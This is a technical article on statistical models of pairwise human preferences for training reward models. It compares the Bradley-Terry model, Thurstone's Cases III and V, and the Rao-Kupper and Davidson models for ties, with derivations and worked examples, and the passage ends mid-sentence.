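# Ties, indifference and unequal variance in reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

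## What does a reward model learn from a comparison of two responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tone or tact. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a second model, called a reward model, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Finally, developers adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher numbers.

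Most reward models turn preferences into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula. The model is simple and often works well, but it has no outcome for a judge who thinks neither response is better, and it assumes the same amount of noise for every response. Statisticians have long had models that drop one restriction or the other. Whether those models would improve the training of language models depends first on how the Bradley-Terry model handles its data.

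### How developers collect preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential version of the method, used to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Human judges watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a judgment of "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and excluded pairs that the judges could not compare.

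The best-known template for language models is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported that such comparisons lack an unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar, and that labellers disagree even when they understand the task the same way and try to be consistent.

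Many projects ask judges how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which makes the judge name a winner even when indifferent (a forced choice). This detail is often lost later, because the most common practice is to reduce every answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, a format that cannot represent a tie. The label also records only which response the judge thought was better, so both may be wrong.

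### From noisy judgements to the Bradley-Terry formula

The same person may prefer response A one day and response B another, and two people may never agree. To account for this, we usually assume that in each comparison a judge places a value on each response that nobody else observes. This value, the response's latent utility, is a random variable with mean r, which the reward model has to estimate, and standard deviation s, the response's dispersion, which measures how much the value varies across judgements. The judge chooses the response with the higher value in that comparison.

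The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the noise has a particular shape. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set it out in the standard way: each latent utility is a fixed value plus an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Suppose A's latent utility comes out at u. Then A wins if B's falls below u, which has probability exp(−e^(−(u − r_B))). Multiply this by the density of A's utility at u, and add up over all values of u:

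P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−(u − r_A)) · exp(−e^(−(u − r_A))) · exp(−e^(−(u − r_B))) du

The substitution t = e^(−u) turns the right-hand side into the integral of e^(r_A) · exp(−t(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))) over t from zero to infinity, which is elementary:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d), where d = r_A − r_B

A Gumbel draw averages about 0.58 rather than zero, but both responses get the same excess, so it cancels. The same identity appears as a theorem in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024). Here σ is the logistic function and d is the reward margin. A has an even chance of being preferred at a margin of 0, a 73 percent chance at a margin of 1, and a 95 percent chance at a margin of 3.

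To fit the reward model, developers adjust its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison they minimise

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3. Now let many judges vote on a single pair, and let a share p of them choose A. The average loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, or equivalently where d = log(p/(1 − p)). The ideal margin is therefore the logarithm of the odds in the vote: 1.10 for a 75–25 vote, 0 for an even one. The InstructGPT agreement rate gives a feel for the scale. If every pair were equally hard, two labellers would agree 72.6 percent of the time when about 84 percent of the pool favoured the same response, and that corresponds to a margin of about 1.6.

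Few real pairs get that many votes. In RLHF, the number of responses is comparable to the number of comparisons, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, whereas chess has few players and many games. A reward model can only estimate the odds on one pair by generalising from votes on similar pairs, so its margin is a smoothed estimate of how a large panel would vote.

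The formula depends only on the margin between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted vote, so no number of comparisons could show which set of scores is correct. The margin is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely, but the level is not. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for some tax advice is no evidence that the poem is better. Developers set the level by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

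### Training a policy against the reward

If developers maximised the reward alone, the policy would drift towards text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and β sets how much a given departure costs. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

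π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The proof is short. Divide the objective by β and collect terms, and for each prompt it becomes log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide.

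For two responses to one prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · exp(d/β)

Training multiplies the reference odds by exp(d/β), and this factor measures the optimisation pressure on the pair. If the reward model fits the vote exactly, the factor equals (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). A 75–25 vote then multiplies the odds by 3 when β is 1, and by 3^10, about 59,000, when β is 0.1. A margin of zero leaves the odds unchanged. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the factor is only their target. The arbitrary constant in the rewards doesn't affect the optimal policy, since Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

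Direct preference optimization (DPO), which that paper introduced, solves the relation for the reward. The reward of y equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for the prompt, so the policy itself supplies an implicit reward. Developers put the difference of two such log terms into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### No ties, and one amount of noise

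The probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "neither is better". The latent utilities are drawn from continuous distributions, so they are never exactly equal, and one response wins however slight the difference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that models of this family reduce any indecision to noise between decisive answers. In its trolley problem examples, a person asked whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to pick either, while the same person asked to choose between a thousand strangers and their own mother has powerful reasons on both sides. Forced to answer, they might toss a coin in either case.

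The assumption of equal noise is easier to overlook, because it looks like a choice of units. Dong and colleagues start with a noise scale τ, so that P = σ(d/τ), and then set τ to 1, which gives every latent utility a standard deviation of about 1.28. This is harmless if all judgements are equally noisy, since doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the vote probabilities unchanged. But if judgements on one kind of pair are three times as noisy as usual, a true margin of 2 wins 66 percent of the votes instead of 88 percent, and a Bradley-Terry fit returns a margin of 0.67. The fitted margin therefore depends on both how much better a response is and how consistently people judge it to be better.

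There is good reason to expect unequal noise, because prompts come from many domains, some much harder to judge than others. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likens the usual practice to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. The idea of latent utility does not require equal noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each response's score as a random variable and recovers the Bradley-Terry model as a special case, and L. L. Thurstone's 1927 models included versions with unequal dispersions.

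Three pairs of responses show how much a margin of zero can cover.

- **The greetings.** A user types "Hi". One response is "Hello! How can I help?" and the other is "Hi there! How can I help?" Nobody cares which. Without a tie button, judges click on one or the other and the votes come out roughly even.
- **The political question.** A user asks whether the country should admit more immigrants. One response argues that it should, the other that it should not. Half the judges have a margin of +4 for the first response and half a margin of −4. Each judge picks their own side 98 percent of the time, and the pooled vote is 50–50.
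- **The toast.** A user wants a toast for a colleague's retirement. The plain response is a few warm sentences that almost everyone finds acceptable. The eccentric one takes the form of a shipping forecast, which some judges love and others hate. The two have the same mean reward and very different dispersions, and again the vote is even.

The Bradley-Terry margin is zero in each case. It would also be zero for a pair with an obvious winner if the judges had clicked at random. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10 percent chance of a random answer on any comparison, but a constant rate does not identify the pairs that got careless answers. The problem is in the data as much as in the formula. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that pairwise comparisons cannot separate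 structural disagreement from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even forced-choice vote is compatible with pure noise, a lasting split or universal indifference.

A reward difference of zero is fine for the greetings, because the policy keeps its old habits and no one minds. On immigration, it preserves whatever lean the reference policy had. For the toast, it preserves the reference policy's rate of shipping forecasts, even for people who will hate them.

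Such split votes are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposed preferences in about 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24 percent in another, HelpSteer2. Most came from matters such as length, format, taste or an ambiguous prompt, and fewer from annotators' mistakes. The reward models they trained still favoured one response when annotators were divided or called a tie. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response a 66 percent chance of being preferred on average, against 79 percent on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 58 and 67 percent. Part of the excess over 50 percent arises because the favoured response is by definition the one with the higher score. That does not explain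 why the predicted margins were about as large on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

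## What do Thurstone's Case V and Case III assume about the spread of judgements?

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had a more general formula twenty-five years before Bradley and Terry published theirs. It lets each item have its own dispersion, and only Case V, the last and simplest of its five special cases, assumes that all the dispersions are equal.

### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he calls a judge's fluctuating reaction to a specimen the discriminal process. He chose a vague name deliberately, because the argument works whether the process is mental, neural or chemical. The discriminal process corresponds to the latent utility, and its standard deviation, the discriminal dispersion, corresponds to the dispersion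 s.

Thurstone held that the scale does not exist until somebody constructs it, so one may space it to make the reactions to a specimen form a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian shape is therefore part of how the scale is defined, and Thurstone did not claim to have discovered it. The assumption can still be tested, because the spacing that works for one specimen must also work for its neighbours.

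The law turns a share of votes into a distance on this scale. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in a share P of the judgements. Let Φ(z) be the proportion of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z, and choose z so that Φ(z) = P. An even vote gives z = 0, a 69 percent vote gives 0.5 and an 84 percent vote gives 1. Then

d = z · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two reactions in a single judgement. (Thurstone wrote r for the correlation, a letter that here stands for the mean reward.) The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions. The same vote therefore implies a larger gap in mean reward when that difference varies more.

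Like the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's law of comparative judgement does not allow for ties. Thurstone conceded that this was "probably not absolutely correct" when the two reactions hardly differ, but he ignored the effect.

### Five cases

The full law has more unknowns than the data can determine. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 vote shares, and if every pair had its own correlation, there would be as many correlations as vote shares, leaving no data to estimate the other unknowns. The five cases reduce the number of unknowns by making progressively stronger assumptions.

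| Case | Who judges | Dispersions | Correlation | Gap in means, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times | May differ | The same for all pairs | z√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) |
| II | Many people, once each | May differ | The same for all pairs | As in Case I |
| III | Either | May differ | Zero | z√(s₁² + s₂²) |
| IV | Either | Differ only moderately | Zero | About 0.71z(s₁ + s₂) |
| V | Either | All equal | Zero | 1.41zs |

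Preference data for language models usually come from many annotators, so they need the extra assumption of Case II, that judgements are Gaussian across the group. The Gaussian shape is part of the definition of the scale for one observer, but for a group it is an empirical claim, and Thurstone thought it safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice. The immigration question splits annotators in this way, because opinions of each response form two separate humps. A single Gaussian would replace them with one broad hump centred on an opinion that hardly anyone holds.

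Case III adds the assumption that a judge's reactions to the two specimens are uncorrelated. Thurstone noted that the correlation could be positive if a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, or negative if an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. He considered zero a safe assumption for complicated things such as handwriting. Four specimens are then enough to solve for the means and dispersions. One specimen fixes the origin and the unit, which leaves three means and three dispersions to find from six vote shares.

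Case IV simplifies hand calculation by replacing the square root with a simple sum, an approximation that is accurate when the dispersions are similar. For dispersions of 0.5 and 2, it gives 1.77 instead of the correct 2.06. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful, but the approximation is unnecessary on a computer.

Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. Thurstone accepted this for coarse measurement but warned that the assumption "should not be made without experimental test".

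Case V's other assumption, zero correlation, is stronger than necessary. *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) showed that any correlation will do as long as it is the same for every pair. The difference between two reactions then has variance 2s²(1 − ρ) for every pair. Since the unit of the scale is arbitrary, one can set this variance to 1, so the gap in means is z, and the data and calculation are unchanged. Mosteller called this a great easing of conditions, because one can readily imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but hardly a set with none at all. He also regarded equal dispersions as a reasonable first approximation. Case V therefore requires the *difference* between two latent utilities to be equally variable for every pair.

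### The formula for Case III

Case III follows from the rule for subtracting Gaussians. Let the latent utilities of two responses be independent Gaussian variables with means r₁ and r₂ and dispersions s₁ and s₂. Their difference is also Gaussian. Its mean is d = r₁ − r₂, and its variance is s₁² + s₂², because the variances of independent quantities add up even when one subtracts the quantities themselves. Response 1 wins when the difference is above zero. Measured in standard deviations, zero lies d/√(s₁² + s₂²) below the mean, so

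P(1 beats 2) = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²))

When both dispersions equal s, this becomes Φ(d/(1.41s)), which is Case V.

Both versions are in current use, often under the same name. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the Case III formula as "Thurstone's model", and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states it for responses to a prompt. Researchers have also applied the method with language models as the judges. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) fitted a "Thurstonian" model to language models' own choices between outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied this approach to 144 scenarios, asked about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, and fitted a mean and a dispersion for every scenario, which is Case III. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used the same set-up for 500 concepts but fixed every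 dispersion at 1, which is Case V.

### The shape of the curve matters little

Case V and the Bradley-Terry model differ only in the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise of equal spread gives the probit curve Φ, and Gumbel noise of equal spread gives the logistic curve σ. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount a psychological explanation for each in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose a person's impression of an item comes from many small stimuli. The impression will be roughly Gaussian if it is the average of the stimuli, and will follow an extreme-value distribution, such as the Gumbel, if it is the strongest of them.

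It is hard to say which story better describes somebody reading two chatbot answers, but the choice makes little difference because the normal and logistic curves nearly coincide once one of them is rescaled. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, gives 1.702 as the factor that minimizes the largest gap between the curves. With a factor of 1.70, that gap is at most one percentage point, according to *Comments on the Handbook of the Logistic Distribution*. For example, when the average margin is one standard deviation of the difference, Case V predicts that the better response wins 84.1 percent of the votes, and the rescaled logistic curve predicts 84.6 percent. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar too.

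The curves differ for nearly unanimous votes. At three standard deviations, the better response's odds of winning are about 740 to 1 (99.9 percent) under Case V and 165 to 1 (99.4 percent) under the rescaled logistic curve. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, puts the ratio of the logistic margin to the Gaussian margin at about 1.6 for close votes, 1.7 for an 88 percent vote and 1.8 for a 96 percent vote. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore stretches the margins of lopsided votes slightly more than a Case V fit does. But most pairs get far too few votes to distinguish 99.4 percent from 99.9 percent.

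Unequal dispersions have a much larger effect. If the dispersion of one response in the pair with the 84 percent vote triples and both means stay the same, the better response wins only 67 percent of the votes. That is a drop of 17 points, compared with the half-point difference from the choice of curve. Replacing Bradley-Terry with Case V therefore changes very little, and unequal dispersions cause almost the same problems for both models.

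### One vote, several possible gaps

Suppose one response beats another 69 percent of the time, so z = 0.5. If both dispersions are 0.71, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 and the means are 0.5 apart. If the dispersions are 0.5 and 2, the standard deviation is 2.06 and the means are 1.03 apart, about twice as far for the same win rate. Case V would give a gap of 0.5 in both cases.

Thurstone objected to the school scales of his day because their makers assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagines three handwriting specimens, each better than the last and 1.5 times as ambiguous. Judges prefer the second to the first 71 percent of the time, and the third to the second just as often, yet the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. He thought it fair to assume equal dispersions for weights that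 looked identical and had been kept at the same temperature, but he doubted the assumption for English compositions, which are much closer to the output of a language model.

Thurstone (1932) checked the assumption in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, using a survey of 250 pupils at a Chicago high school. For each of the 78 possible pairs from a list of 13 nationalities and races, the pupils marked the one they would rather associate with, guessing if they had to. The Case V scores reproduced the vote shares with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the Case III scores. Case V's average error was largest, at 5.8 points, on comparisons involving Jews, the group for which Case III estimated the widest spread of attitudes.

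Some of this improvement was inevitable, because Case III had twelve more parameters to adjust and Thurstone tested both models on the same votes he had used to fit them. But his plots gave him a second reason to doubt Case V. If all dispersions are equal, plotting one item's z-values against another's, opponent by opponent, should give a line with a slope of 1, and his plots did not. He also warned that his estimates of the individual dispersions were rough.

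### The score depends on the opponents

Under Case V, the score of a high-dispersion response depends on which responses it was compared with, which makes the error more serious than a constant one would be.

Suppose the ordinary retirement toasts all have a dispersion of 0.71, so Case V measures the gaps between them correctly. The shipping forecast has a dispersion of 2 and a true mean of 0. The difference between it and any ordinary toast then has a standard deviation of 2.12, but Case V assumes 1.

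| True mean of the ordinary toasts it meets | Votes won by the shipping forecast | Score under Case V |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 83% | −1.06 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.06 |

In the first row, the shipping forecast wins less often than Case V predicts for a response two points better than its opponents, so Case V gives it too low a score. In the last row, it loses less often than Case V predicts, so its score is too high. The score is always 47 percent of the way from its opponents' mean to its own true mean, so it is highest against the strongest opponents, even though the forecast loses most of those comparisons.

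As a result, developers who collect preferences in rounds can see a score change when opinions haven't. As the policy improves, new comparisons are between the shipping forecast and better toasts, and the forecast's fitted score rises even if nobody thinks differently of it.

Mosteller (1951), in a second paper under the same title as his first, shows that if only one item has an unusual dispersion, the customary method misplaces that item but still spaces all the others correctly. However, the customary method requires every item to have been compared with every other, and preference data for language models are much sparser. Suppose two toasts with ordinary dispersions have means of −2 and 2, and each has been compared only with the shipping forecast. Case V then puts the toasts 1.9 points apart instead of 4, even though neither has an unusual dispersion.

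### What Case III allows and what it forbids

A model with a free dispersion for every response might look flexible enough to fit any set of votes. It isn't, and the easiest way to see its limits is to compare three responses at a time. Suppose that A beats B in at least half of the votes and that B beats C in at least half. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, distinguish three conditions on the vote between A and C:

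- **Weak transitivity:** A gets at least half of the votes.
- **Moderate transitivity:** A's share is above the smaller of the other two winning shares, unless all three are equal.
- **Strong transitivity:** A's share is at least as large as the larger of the other two.

Case V and the Bradley-Terry model always satisfy strong transitivity. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two margins, and a larger margin always means a larger share of the vote.

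Case III can break this rule. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and dispersions of 0.5, 0.5 and 4, then A beats B 92 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 92 percent of the time, but A does so only 69 percent of the time because judgements of C vary so much.

Real judgements often satisfy moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67 percent against the one with a different shape. He and Natenzon also find moderate transitivity without strong transitivity in choices between lotteries and in the mating choices of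 female frogs.

Case III cannot produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The dispersions appear only in the denominator of d/√(s₁² + s₂²), so they can bring a vote closer to even but cannot reverse it. Every majority therefore goes to the response with the higher mean, which rules out a cycle because the means have a fixed order.

Case III also satisfies moderate transitivity. The proof treats the standard deviation of the difference as if it were a distance between two responses. Write w_AB for √(s_A² + s_B²), and similarly for the other pairs. Squaring both sides confirms the triangle inequality, w_AC < w_AB + w_BC. Each margin equals z · w, so

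z_AC = (z_AB · w_AB + z_BC · w_BC) / w_AC

If we replace w_AC in the denominator with the larger number w_AB + w_BC, the right-hand side becomes a weighted average of z_AB and z_BC, which is never below the smaller of the two. The true z_AC is larger than this average unless all three votes are even. He and Natenzon prove the converse for a wider class of models, showing that any set of votes that satisfies moderate transitivity fits F(d/w) for some increasing function F and some distance w.

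Moderate transitivity is a real restriction. With three responses in a known order of merit, the three winning shares can be ranked by size in six ways under weak transitivity, four under moderate and two under strong. With five responses, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that weak transitivity does. Even so, it is too loose to serve as a statistical model by itself. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that it does not permit meaningful estimation of the vote probabilities, whereas strong transitivity does. Case III's predictive power must therefore come from the Gaussian formula and from having only two numbers per response.

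Because Case III gives each response only a mean and a dispersion, it also assumes that a response's noise is the same in every comparison. He and Natenzon retell an example of L. J. Savage's, in which a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. Offered a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, the child at once prefers it to the first but still hesitates between it and the pony. Case III can reproduce this by giving the pony a large dispersion. Suppose there is also a second pony with a better saddle, each improved version beats its plain version 95 percent of the time, and the plain bicycle and plain pony get equal votes. If the plain pony has the larger dispersion, the saddled pony must beat the plain bicycle at least 95 percent of the time, because the plain bicycle has the same mean as the plain pony and less noise. If the plain bicycle has the larger dispersion, the bicycle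 with the bell must likewise beat the plain pony at least 95 percent of the time. A model can keep the child hesitant in both comparisons only if it allows correlated utilities.

A large dispersion can also reflect differences in taste between people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time. If the two chocolate snacks have equal dispersions, Case III fits these figures exactly when the dispersion of fruit snacks is about 18 times as large. Yet people whose choices have no noise can produce the same figures, so fruit snacks need not be harder to judge than chocolate. Si constructs a population in which 39 percent always put fruit snacks first, the rest always choose KitKat, and most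 of the first group rank KitKat above M&M's.

Differences in taste can even produce results that no choice of dispersions will fit. In Si's example, the classic voting paradox, three equal groups rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the three options equal scores. Case III cannot reproduce the votes either, because each option would need a higher mean than the one it beats.

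## How do the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give a probability to a tie?

Case III lets the noise differ between responses, but every judgement must still pick a winner. Thurstone admitted that this fails when two reactions hardly differ, but he did not pursue the problem. Preference theorists later returned to it because they wanted to know how indifference affects the logic of choice. Statisticians who worked on food and colour tests also took it up, because their judges kept answering "no preference" and they needed a way to use those answers.

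### Differences too small to notice

Psychologists call the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect a just noticeable difference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, applied the idea to preferences. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) retells his example, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so the last has five. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which contradicts their preference for the first.

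Luce therefore dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive and described a weaker kind of ordering, the semiorder. In the version that Suzuki takes from Scott and Suppes, a semiorder meets three conditions:

- Nothing beats itself.
- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If w beats x and x beats y, then any other item z either loses to w or beats y.

Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of items, these conditions hold exactly when each item can be given a utility u, and a positive threshold δ can be found, such that x beats y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. It is easy to prove that such a threshold implies the conditions. For example, if w beats x and x beats y, then u(w) > u(y) + 2δ, so no item z can have a utility within δ of both u(w) and u(y).

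A dataset of chatbot comparisons can likewise contain a tie between responses A and B, a tie between B and C, and a clear win for A over C, even if no judge made a mistake.

A semiorder has no noise, however, so the same judge always gives the same answer about the same two cups. A usable model must include both the threshold and noise.

### A threshold in Thurstone's model

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, put the two together, and Glenn and David published the model in 1960. It keeps Thurstone's Gaussian latent utilities and changes only the rule for answering. The judge names A if A's latent utility exceeds B's by more than t, names B if B's exceeds A's by more than t, and otherwise declares a tie. The number t is the indifference threshold. Under Case V, with the unit chosen so that the difference between the two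 latent utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the rule gives

P(A wins) = Φ(d − t)

P(B wins) = Φ(−d − t)

P(tie) = Φ(d + t) − Φ(d − t)

With t = 0, ties vanish and Case V returns. If we shrink the noise to nothing instead, we get Luce's semiorder.

When judges can declare a tie, their votes on one pair provide two separate shares, which are enough to estimate both the margin d and the threshold t. Forced-choice votes provide only one share, which is enough to estimate only d. Weng (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, sets out the calculation. If 50 percent of judges choose A, 30 percent declare a tie and 20 percent choose B, then A's wins plus the ties make 80 percent, and the corresponding z-value, 0.84, estimates d + t. B's wins plus the ties make 50 percent, and the corresponding z-value, 0, estimates t − d. The threshold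 is half the sum of the two z-values and the margin is half their difference, so both are 0.42.

Each pair of items gives its own estimate of the threshold t, but the model has only one t, so Glenn and David used least squares to choose the value that best fits all the pairs.

### Rao and Kupper: the threshold in the Bradley-Terry model

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper made the same change to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges have no real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. In their model, a judge therefore names a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α.

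The formula takes one step. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's latent utility exceeds B's with probability σ(d). To win now, A must exceed B by at least α. That is as hard as beating a response whose mean reward is α higher than B's, so the probability is σ(d − α). Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives a picture of the same thing. The Bradley-Terry probability is the area under a logistic density to the right of −d, and Rao and Kupper moved the boundary α to the right. Writing ν for e^α, we get

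P(A wins) = σ(d − α) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + ν·e^(r_B))

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + ν·e^(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) = (ν² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

To check the last equality, let x = e^d. The two win probabilities are then x/(x + ν) and 1/(1 + νx). Subtracting both from 1 leaves (ν² − 1)x/[(x + ν)(1 + νx)], which is ν² − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities.

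To compute the probability that a response wins, the Rao-Kupper model multiplies its opponent's strength, e^r, by ν. When ν is 1, α is 0 and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses each win with probability 1/(1 + ν) and tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3. The threshold α is then ln 3, or 1.10, which is about 0.6 standard deviations of the perceived difference.

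Thresholds also work for the finer scales that many annotation projects use. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) derives a model for graded answers from random utilities and includes tie models as special cases. For a five-point scale, we could add a second threshold at 3, beyond which a judge answers "much better". At a margin of 2, the five answers from "A much better" to "B much better" would have probabilities of 27, 44, 25, 4 and 1 percent.

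### Davidson: the tie as a geometric mean

Roger Davidson derived the probabilities in his 1970 model from two properties they ought to have, without using a threshold.

One is Luce's choice axiom, which Luce proposed in 1959, three years after his paper on semiorders. As Chen and colleagues state it, the odds between the two possible winners should equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^(r_A) / e^(r_B) = e^d

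The Rao-Kupper model violates this axiom. At d = 1 and ν = 3, A wins 47.5 percent of the time and B 10.9 percent, a ratio of 4.35, while the axiom requires 2.72. The threshold turns narrow wins into ties, and narrow wins make up a larger share of the weaker response's wins. Discarding the ties and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the rest therefore gives a margin of 1.47 instead of 1.

Davidson's other requirement is that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). Ties are therefore most likely when the two sides are equally strong, and their probability falls to zero when one side has no chance of winning.

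The rest is arithmetic. By the choice axiom, the win probabilities are k·e^(r_A) and k·e^(r_B) for some number k. If we call the constant of proportionality 2ν, the tie probability is 2ν·k·√(e^(r_A)·e^(r_B)). All three must add up to 1, which fixes k. Dividing through by e^(r_A) gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2))

P(B wins) = e^(−d) · P(A wins)

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) · P(A wins)

At ν = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Equally good responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so they tie half the time when ν = 1. Some authors use a single letter for the whole factor 2ν. Yan (2014) writes it as θ in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, so a value of 1 in Chen and colleagues' notation is 2 in Yan's.

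The choice axiom implies that the votes left after removing ties follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same margin d. Ties still affect the ranking of the items. Yan notes that when every item meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them as if a win earned two points, a tie one and a loss none. This is because a win contributes the winner's whole strength to the formula, while a tie contributes the square root of each side's strength. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends the model to ties in comparisons of more than two items, as when a labeller ranks nine responses at once.

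Davidson's geometric mean can seem like a mathematical convenience with no judge behind it. But at ν = 1 the three probabilities simplify to

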